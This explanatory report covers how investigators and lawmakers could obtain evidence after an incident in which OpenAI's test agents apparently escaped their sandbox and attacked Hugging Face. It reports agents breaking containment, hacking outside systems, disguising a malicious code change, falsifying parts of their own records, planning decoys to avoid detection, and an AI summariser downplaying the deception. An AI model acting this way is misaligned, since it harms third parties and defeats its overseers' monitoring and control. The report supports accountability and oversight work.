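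A developer may not provide the records an investigator asks for, even when the request is clear. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked OpenAI for logs of the July incidents. By his account, the company replied on 31 August without providing the logs, and instead referred him to its published reports, its conference talk and the outside researchers' assessment.

For experiments on the model, the request should specify the exact version, the settings (including any random seeds) and which safety filters were on. It should also ask for proof that this version produced the behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call such proof "model version attestation", meaning a verifiable, timestamped link between what a system did and the version, settings and stored documents behind it. Investigators need it most when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer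 can then update or retire the model without telling anyone. No standard mechanism for this exists yet, so an investigator may have to settle for a signed statement and a hash of the weights.

To find what caused the behaviour, the investigator should ask for change logs as well as training data. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record, for every new version, what changed in the data, the feedback, the learning methods and the surrounding software. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the chatbot's standing instructions. With a change log, an investigator could find such a change at once, without searching the training data.

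The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain. One researcher told METR that the developer had trained agents to collaborate with one another in certain cases, which could account for their readiness to take orders from strangers on a message board. An investigator with the training records could look for those episodes and see which other models had been trained on them. The investigator could also check whether the main attacking model had generated training data for other models, since its behavior might then persist in products the public uses. METR's terms did not allow it to pursue either question.

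Neither list includes records of the company's own decisions. This is odd for Ezell and colleagues, because they took inspiration from an aviation scheme that classifies accident causes at four levels, including organisational influences and unsafe supervision. Their framework has no equivalent of either. METR would interview staff, but its questions are about the models.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office ordered OpenAI to describe every safety measure it had applied to the test and to produce everything about how it learned of the intrusion, along with complaints about the safety of model testing. With these records, an investigator could check the press reports that the states relied on, including one that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The request should also cover informal records. In the copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its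 president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

It also helps to ask what searches and analyses the developer has already run. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently, and that its witness's testimony in April 2026 showed otherwise. If they are right, asking for existing analyses and the names of those who ran them might have avoided more than a year of argument. Developers may have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this material, but Alabama's terms at least require OpenAI to list each document it withholds and explain why.

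### Choose how deep to go

Investigators can have roughly three levels of access to an AI system. Black-box access covers only what went into and came out of the system. Grey-box access adds the logs and surrounding software, and white-box access also includes the model's internals and training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun show the difference with an invented incident that three parties investigate. A financial firm uses another company's AI assistant, which steers clients towards a fraudulent product over several weeks and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be corrupted training examples, a corrupted document in the collection the assistant searches, hidden instructions in something it read, a model update, or weak controls on transactions.

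| Investigator and access | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator: outputs only | The assistant steered clients systematically | Whether the cause lay in the model or in the material it read |
| Financial firm: logs, prompts and tool records | The corrupted document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the recorded transaction checks ran as configured | What inside the model was responsible |
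| Model's developer: weights and training data | Corrupted training examples are linked to the steering | Certain proof, because the methods for tracing behaviour to data are approximate |

By the time the regulator investigates, the developer has updated the model, so the regulator may be testing a different system. It can try to build a substitute model that behaves similarly, but a finding about the substitute is weak evidence about the original. The firm can replay the incident with and without the suspect document, which at least lets it rule out some possible causes.

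The example is useful but a little too neat, since its inventors decided the cause in advance. It also gives the deepest access to the developer, which has the most to lose. A developer that finds corrupted examples in its own training data may be right, but its report gives a regulator no new way to check the finding. The confidence that Dehghantanha and Homayoun assign to the finding is confidence in the method and doesn't cover the developer's honesty. To check the finding, an outsider needs enough access to repeat the decisive test.

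An investigator can choose how much access to seek based on the decision at hand. Outputs may be enough to warn the public that a product is dangerous, if the behaviour can be repeated. An investigator needs logs to find out whether a safeguard ran or the order of events. Determining whether a proposed fix addresses the cause or only hides it requires the model and its training data. METR's access at OpenAI fell between the second and third levels because it had the agents' written reasoning, which few outsiders see, but not the main model or its training data.

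Investigators can have white-box access without taking the weights off the developer's premises. Ezell and colleagues suggest on-site visits or special interfaces, and would reserve such access for incidents severe enough to justify it. They cite the British and American AI safety institutes' joint pre-release testing of OpenAI's o1 model as a precedent for collaboration.

### Check what is missing

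A developer can hand over many genuine transcripts and still accidentally leave out the important ones. METR found a way to test for this because it had two records of the same events: the agents' transcripts and the message board they had used to communicate. If the transcripts were complete, every message on the board should appear in a transcript at the point where an agent wrote it.

METR randomly sampled 100 messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding files. It had an AI system search all roughly 1,300 transcripts for the origin of each message, and try other methods if the first search failed. The system found the exact action behind 93 messages. It traced six more to an agent, or to a program an agent had left running, without finding the action itself. One message had no identifiable author.

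METR concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it, because some broke off early and others had lost stretches when an agent's computing environment reset. This is consistent with a separate estimate that resets caused a loss of 3–4%. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to nearly 100% for the count of 99, and from about 86% to 97% for the count of 93.

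The same test had exposed the poor quality of the earlier collection of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched harder and found six. It then drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced a quarter of them, which it raised to an estimate of 30% to allow for some it had missed. The original 15 messages were enough to show that most of the evidence was missing, though far too few to measure how much.

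An investigator can use this method wherever two records were created separately. One of them could be a victim's server logs or a cloud provider's billing data. However, the test covers only what the starting record covers. METR sampled messages, so agents that read the board but rarely wrote on it were barely represented, and the sample could not reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through its software repository. METR thought this plausible but did not investigate it carefully, and both METR and OpenAI found agents exchanging material on outside services.

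Investigators should also inspect what the developer has set aside as irrelevant. The full copy of the board contained about 20 million entries, and METR worked with the 1.2 million that followed the agents' usual message format. METR and an OpenAI researcher examined the other 18.8 million and confirmed that they did not look like deliberate communication. METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing had been redacted and on having noticed no sign of redactions. Agents had altered some of the records, so investigators should check that records are authentic as well as complete.

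All of this depended on AI systems reading the records, and METR warned that these systems were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The systems produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were hard to follow and often failed to highlight the main findings.

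The errors of judgment were more worrying. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The AI system that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI system to review the summary, it said the summary might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since other agents had approved it. Both systems were the same model, so the review was hardly independent.

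The completeness test could also be wrong, because an AI system traced the messages. If it failed to trace a message, the collection would look less complete than it was, and a false match would make it look more complete. Before relying on such a system, an investigator can test it on messages whose authors are already known and count its mistakes. A person can then check a random selection of its matches by hand, including those that look obvious. METR tested its time estimates in a similar way, by hiding known times and seeing how closely its method recovered them.

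Investigators also need to preserve their own work. METR's account of its first visit mentions "some other sweeps we no longer recall", and the researchers left OpenAI's offices without copies of some of the agents' reasoning they had meant to collect. These gaps are understandable after six hurried days, but in court a company's lawyers would ask for every search the investigator had run, including those that found nothing, and for the instructions given to any AI system that ran them.

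## What the law already compels

Investigators need to know what a developer can legally refuse to hand over, because offering a lighter penalty in exchange for evidence gains nothing if the developer already had to provide it. In the United States, the minimum that AI developers must provide is still small. State laws require a short report after a narrow set of incidents, and officials can use older, more general powers to demand documents and testimony. The European Union can demand considerably more, at least on paper.

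### Reporting duties

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each require developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that all three define the term identically. The text of California's law, as published by CounselStack, a legal database, lists four kinds:

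- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

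A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

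According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), late amendments narrowed California's definition by limiting some of its categories to incidents that actually cause harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm. It defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

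The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for the serious-incident reports that the AI Act requires. A company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

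| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after learning of it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
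| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether it involved internal use | Same four items | Little more than a date and a summary | Chain of events, model involved, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
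| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois deadlines and penalties come from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

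An investigator would learn very little from the American reports. Arnold and Llerena list what people wanted to know after the Hugging Face attack, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how OpenAI detected the breach, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. A developer could leave all of this out and still file a complete report. It also has no duty under these provisions to correct the report later, which matters because a company may leave its report uncorrected, as Cruise did. In both California and New York, a developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended version.

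New York may later require more. Its new office can make rules about what developers must report or publish after an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Two of the law's provisions will also be useful to investigators straight away. Large developers must name three people to answer government inquiries, and a developer that redacts a document the law requires it to publish must keep the unredacted information for five years.

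Illinois is also the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits will be annual from 2028, and the law includes rules on auditors' access and on how long developers must keep the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. After an incident, an investigator could compare the developer's account with what it had told its auditor beforehand.

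The American penalties are too small to worry a leading developer. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows that California can penalise only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. Smaller developers with a powerful enough model must also report incidents, but this section sets no penalty for failing to do so. The EU's maximum penalty rises with a developer's turnover, and would be €600 million for a turnover of €20 billion.

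Developers should also assume that an enforcement agency will read whatever they file. Illinois sends reports directly to its attorney general, the only official who can seek penalties under the law. New York's office must consider passing them to the state's attorney general, and California's may share them with other agencies. The public will see much less, because California and New York exempt the reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences a report in California will have. Whether a developer can get leniency for a report it had to file depends on prosecutors' policies.

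### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attack caused no known death or injury and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's conditions in July and found each of them uncertain.

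They could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to finish the task. The evidence of deception is stronger now. METR found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited METR's account of agents that worried about being caught and planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. Snow testified sixteen days before METR published any of these findings.

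The law also excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena's narrow reading of this exclusion fits the text better than the one in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which takes it to cover the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The exclusion applies to tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill, not whether agents would evade their developer's monitoring.

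The remaining condition is that the incident must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest to meet, since the attack caused limited financial harm and fell far short of mass injury. But the definition of catastrophic risk mentions both unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. A prosecutor could argue that an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents shows that a much more damaging one has become more likely. OpenAI could reply that nearly every improvement in capability makes more damaging attacks more likely.

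Both arguments are reasonable, which is a serious weakness in a reporting law because the developer first decides whether an incident qualifies and has an obvious interest in the answer. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the decision often depends on facts that only an investigation could establish, even though the report is supposed to help officials decide whether to investigate. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced capabilities in dangerous fields or reveal a failure of safeguards, whether or not anyone was hurt. A company busy containing an incident could send a brief notice first and the details later.

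A duty to report would have made little difference in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced its role two weeks before California's deadline would have expired, and the announcement contained more than the four items the state requires. The law's limits matter more for incidents that outsiders have not noticed. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website.

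European law might have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the code of practice explicitly includes cyberattacks and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches. But the Act's duties apply to companies that put models on the EU market, and most of the attackers were copies of an unreleased model. OpenAI could also have disputed whether the harm was serious enough to require a report. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI at the time, because its power to impose fines began on 2 August.

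SB 53 also lets California hold developers to account when no harm has occurred. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks and may not make misleading statements about their compliance, according to Fortune's (2026) report on an early complaint. In that complaint, a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed this. An attorney general who suspects a breach of these rules has a reason to investigate even if no law required an incident report.

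California's politicians already want the law to require more. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required annual outside audits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California should make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents.

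### Powers to demand evidence

An official can start investigating without an incident report. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate merely because it suspects a violation, or even to assure itself that there is none. Its demand for information must fall within its authority, be reasonably specific and seek information relevant to the inquiry. Investigators can easily meet this standard, so a developer will rarely defeat a well-drafted subpoena altogether, though it may be able to narrow one.

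In the United States, the authority to compel developers to cooperate has mostly come from consumer-protection law. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*, reported that Alabama was investigating whether OpenAI's practices had broken such laws. These laws are poorly suited to an attack in which one company's test damaged another company's systems and no consumer bought anything. OpenAI could argue that an internal experiment is not a consumer transaction. Alabama would have a stronger case if it asked whether OpenAI had misled customers about how safely it tests its models.

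In his subpoena, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asks for details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. According to Duball, Bonta said developers could be held legally accountable if they failed to keep their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing. OpenAI had disclosed on 30 September that it had notified 100 outside organisations whose security controls its models had bypassed, or whose services they might have disrupted. An investigator should ask for a list of those organisations, because each may have logs that OpenAI does not control.

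The FTC can act nationwide. It has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Testimony is valuable because an executive has to answer follow-up questions under oath, without the weeks that lawyers can spend drafting a written reply.

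A company cannot avoid these demands by claiming that the documents would incriminate it. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves, but the Supreme Court has long held that it does not protect corporations. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the court ruled that even a man who was the president and only shareholder of his company had to hand over its records, although they might incriminate him personally. Prosecutors could not, however, tell a jury that he was the one who had produced them.

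Employees can claim the privilege against self-incrimination for their own testimony, which lets them refuse to answer if a truthful answer could help convict them of a crime. But a court in a civil case may draw an unfavourable conclusion from their silence, and a private employer may dismiss them for refusing to cooperate. Prosecutors can force the testimony if they promise not to use it, or any evidence it leads them to, against the witness, though this makes it much harder to prosecute that person later.

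An investigator can therefore obtain the email that approved a test but may be unable to make its author explain it. In the Hugging Face attack, this could matter most for the restart on 7 July, because the documents may show that people approved it but not what they understood about the danger. An employee who reasonably fears prosecution would have to decide whether to talk, and their lawyer's advice may differ from the company's.

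The EU's AI Office has powers that no American agency has over AI developers. It can require a company to provide the documentation the AI Act obliges it to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses, or supplies incorrect or misleading information, risks the same fine of up to 3% of turnover.

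This access would let an investigator run the kind of experiment that METR could not. But the Commission has had these powers only since August 2026 and has yet to show how they work after a serious incident. It is also unclear whether they would apply to an unreleased model like the main attacker.

### Letters, pledges and a bill

Many of the most pointed questions in autumn 2026 came from people who could not compel an answer. In a letter of 9 September, Blumenthal asked Sam Altman seven questions and requested replies by 24 September. He asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and carried out unauthorised activities. He also asked when the company's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. These questions concern decisions by OpenAI's leadership, which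 METR had agreed not to examine.

Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions, due by 1 October, and planned a subcommittee investigation, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but a letter from an individual member has no legal force. Mission Local wrote that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". House Democrats discussed setting up a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won back the chamber in November, but it could not start work before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

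The letters are still useful to an investigator because OpenAI's answers, or its failure to answer, show which facts it is reluctant to discuss. Knowingly giving Congress a false answer on an important point can be a crime, so a company that replies has a reason to be careful. But a company can also stay silent, or answer a narrower question than the one it received, and face only political consequences.

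The White House also took a voluntary approach. In late September, OpenAI and other leading developers agreed with the Trump administration to strengthen their internal oversight and accept independent audits, under a framework that Duball describes as nonbinding. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said developers would have to make the commitments more specific and work out how to put them into practice. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who played a large part in shaping the commitments, called the framework "a start".

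A separate White House framework, under which the government reviews powerful models before release, was still secret when advocacy groups called for its publication in September. While it is secret, outsiders cannot check whether companies keep any promises they made under it. Public promises are easier to enforce because the FTC can treat a company's false claims about its own practices as deceptive. An investigator should therefore record exactly what each company promised and when, even if the promise was not binding.

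Companies' own reporting policies vary too much to fill the gap. A November 2025 comparison by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025) included OpenAI's description of its formal incident-response plans, some of them specific to AI safety. The institute found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind.

The FRONTIER Act is the bill that comes closest to a national reporting duty. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four cosponsors from both parties on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Developers would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer or loss of control, even if no one had been hurt. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified as a loss of control, though the bill does not define the term clearly enough to be certain.

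The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January. It also repeats some of the states' mistakes. It specifies very little about what a report must contain and leaves the rest to later regulation. The Commerce Department would receive the reports and could suspend a dangerous model in an emergency, but it could not subpoena documents or witnesses under the bill. The bill would also override the incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. A proposal for a new investigating body would address a different problem, which is who follows up on the reports.

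### What compulsion misses

Someone drafting a subpoena has to know roughly what records exist. Alabama's lawyers relied largely on what was already public. In early September, after Alabama had sent its subpoena, outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known by June. A request only for records of the July attack would not have covered these posts. A request for "all incidents" would cover more, but the company would have to interpret it and could reasonably object that the search had no clear limits. Even an honest company may not know what records it has. Anthropic found its January incident only while assembling transcripts for METR.

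Delay helps the company more than the investigator. OpenAI's lawyers can negotiate over the scope of a subpoena, deliver documents in batches and object to individual requests. If talks fail, the agency usually has to ask a court to enforce its demand, and the company may be able to appeal. Such disputes can last for years. In their copyright case, the News Plaintiffs were still arguing in 2026 about what OpenAI had told the court in September 2024. Some of the company's objections may be justified, especially where users' private conversations are involved. But a safety investigator needs to know within days whether the same fault affects a model people are using now.

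Legal compulsion also gets investigators answers more easily than it helps them understand an incident. A subpoena can require written answers, as Alabama's did, and a witness under oath has to respond to questions, but neither the company nor the witness has to point out that investigators are asking the wrong ones. US investigators also have no clear power to make engineers rerun an experiment, build a tool to search the transcripts or work out why a model behaved as it did.

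OpenAI's staff did some of this for METR without any legal duty. For example, METR learned about the agents' training in collaboration because an OpenAI researcher mentioned it. Alabama announced its subpoena two days before METR published that remark, so the state's lawyers had no particular reason to ask about the training.

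## How leniency for companies works

Prosecutors offer leniency to encourage companies to volunteer evidence, explain it and point out what prosecutors have missed, which a subpoena rarely achieves. But prosecutors can defer or drop only charges they could have brought. After an AI incident there may be no charge to bring, even if a person who did what the AI system did would clearly have committed a crime.

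### Is there a charge to drop?

The obvious US law to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Under the Act, it is an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage as a result. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a developer could plausibly commit this offence by giving a very capable model a hacking task, switching off its safeguards and leaving it connected to outside networks. It cites *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

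The comparison with Morris helps prosecutors less than it seems to, because they must prove that the access was intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged how much trouble it would cause. OpenAI's staff set their agents to attack test programs, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that no human at the company intended to hack Hugging Face.

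Prosecutors might get round this with the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which a court can treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that intent will be hardest to prove when an agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated, unless they had ignored warnings or disabled safety controls. OpenAI had switched off one model's filters, and it restarted large-scale tests soon after finding that agents had broken into an internal system. But it had spent about two days investigating that break-in, which is hard to reconcile with deliberately avoiding the facts. As of July 2026, Alston & Bird knew of no criminal case under the Act about autonomous hacking by AI agents. A June 2026 executive order told the Justice Department to prioritise hacking cases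 that involve AI, but did not change what prosecutors have to prove.

Prosecutors have also struggled in older cases involving dangerous products. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* recounts how Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the design flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged only the backup driver, which should worry anyone who wants to learn how a company made its decisions.

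If a customer uses a model to commit a crime, prosecutors generally have to show that the developer intended to help. Just Security contrasts the managers of the website Backpage with FedEx. Backpage's staff edited prostitution advertisements to help them escape detection, and three of its executives were convicted at trial. FedEx gave illegal online pharmacies the same delivery service as everyone else, and prosecutors dropped their case against it four days into the trial.

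English law poses a similar problem because its basic hacking offence requires "intent to secure access" to a program or data, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). Prosecutors in both countries also need a human being, not an AI agent, whose guilt they can attribute to the company. In the United States this can be any employee who was doing their job and meant to benefit the company, while in England it needs to be a senior manager.

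The easiest crimes to charge may therefore be ones that people commit after the incident, such as filing a false report or destroying records. Cruise's charge was of this kind. So a developer that tells the truth about an accident may face no charge that prosecutors could drop, in which case leniency gives it no reason to help.

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new offence to fill the gap. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. The proposal is based on a British offence of failing to prevent fraud, which also requires the company to prove that its procedures were reasonable.

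The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would instead extend the existing American rule so that an AI system's conduct counts as that of the company that controls and benefits from it, much as an employee's does. Slabe objects that this would ignore how careful the company had been. Courts would also have to infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful behaviour that may be hard to prove. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* also raises the possibility of an offence of recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm.

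Slabe's offence would suit an investigator best because the company would have to prove that it took precautions. Withholding test results, warnings and approvals would weaken its defence, so it would have a reason both to create those records and to hand them over. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, including who approved it, as a defence against a charge of recklessness.

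But a high harm threshold would exclude the Hugging Face attack, as California's reporting law did. It is also unclear which precautions count as reasonable because, as Cotra argued, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might escape control. So Slabe's assurance that a responsible developer would have little to worry about is too optimistic, at least until courts have decided a few cases. A new offence could not apply to the attacks of July 2026, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

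### What the Justice Department offers

When there is a crime to charge, the US Justice Department's policy of 10 March 2026 sets out roughly what a company can expect. It applies to all federal corporate crime except certain antitrust offences. According to the department's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*, the aim is to get companies to come forward so that the department can hold the individual wrongdoers accountable. There are three possible outcomes.

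| Outcome | Conditions | What the company gets | What it still owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declination (Part I) | Voluntary self-disclosure, full cooperation, prompt repair of the problem and no aggravating circumstances | No charges | All profits from the misconduct, and compensation for victims |
| Non-prosecution agreement (Part II) | Full cooperation and repair, but either the good-faith report failed the test of voluntariness or aggravating circumstances justify a criminal settlement | An agreement lasting less than three years, no monitor, and 50–75% off the fine | The rest of the fine, and the terms of the agreement |
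| Prosecutors' choice (Part III) | Any other case | At most 50% off the fine | Whatever prosecutors decide, which may include a monitor |

Prosecutors take the Part II discount from the bottom of the fine range in the federal sentencing guidelines. They normally start there in Part III too if the company has cooperated fully and fixed the problem. If that range began at $400 million, a company with a Part II agreement would pay between $100 million and $200 million. A company that reported nothing but cooperated very well once caught could pay as little as $200 million.

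This overlap is new. The May 2025 version of the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, on which the current policy is based, fixed the Part II discount at 75%. A company that made an honest but unsuccessful attempt to disclose was therefore guaranteed a lower fine than one that had waited. Such a company no longer has that guarantee, but it can still expect a short agreement and no monitor.

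The policy does not mention deferred prosecution agreements, such as the one Cruise signed. The National Law Review's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026) says it is unclear whether prosecutors still intend to use them. Part III leaves the form of a settlement open, so prosecutors probably can. According to Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), a company that did not report itself may still receive a declination under other department policies.

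Aggravating circumstances include the seriousness of the offence, how widespread it was in the company, the severity of the harm and the company's criminal record. A previous case counts if it was resolved in the last five years, or if it involved similar misconduct at any time. Prosecutors may still decline to charge after weighing these circumstances against the company's disclosure, cooperation and efforts to put things right.

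Severe harm is an aggravating circumstance, so a developer can rely least on the promise of a declination after the worst incidents, when investigators most need its help. In *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), Covington & Burling also asks whether national-security prosecutors will keep considering factors from their old policy, such as the involvement of senior managers and the threat to national security. Both could matter in a case about a model that hacks.

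### What counts as voluntary

A disclosure is voluntary only if it meets five conditions, which Debevoise & Plimpton sets out:

1. The company reports in good faith to the appropriate part of the Justice Department.
2. The department does not already know about the misconduct.
3. The company had no existing obligation to disclose it to the department.
4. Neither disclosure by someone else nor a government investigation is imminent.
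5. The company reports reasonably promptly after becoming aware of the misconduct.

If an employee reports the misconduct both internally and to the department, the company can still qualify for leniency by reporting it as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after the internal report.

The policy does not define "promptly". *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Justice Department official who said in 2023 that reports made within six months had mostly been treated as timely. The chemical company Albemarle waited about nine months, and prosecutors decided that was too long. A developer does not have to finish its own inquiry before reporting, which matters because working out why a model behaved as it did may take weeks.

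A report under one of the new AI laws would probably not be enough to earn a developer leniency from the Justice Department. None of these laws requires the developer to tell the department, so the duty to report would not in itself make a disclosure involuntary. But a report made only to a regulator or a state generally does not qualify, although prosecutors may accept one made in good faith. According to the National Law Review, this exception could help companies that did not at first see a possible crime. A company that does see one should write to the department on the same day it reports to the state, because officials may pass the state report on.

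The Hugging Face dates show how little time a developer may have to report. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack had involved a federal crime by OpenAI, and that the company had reported it to the Justice Department on 21 July, the day it publicly announced its role. The report would probably have been prompt, because OpenAI had traced the attack to its own models only the day before. But prosecutors might have asked whether it should have realised sooner, given the trouble in its software repository on 4 July.

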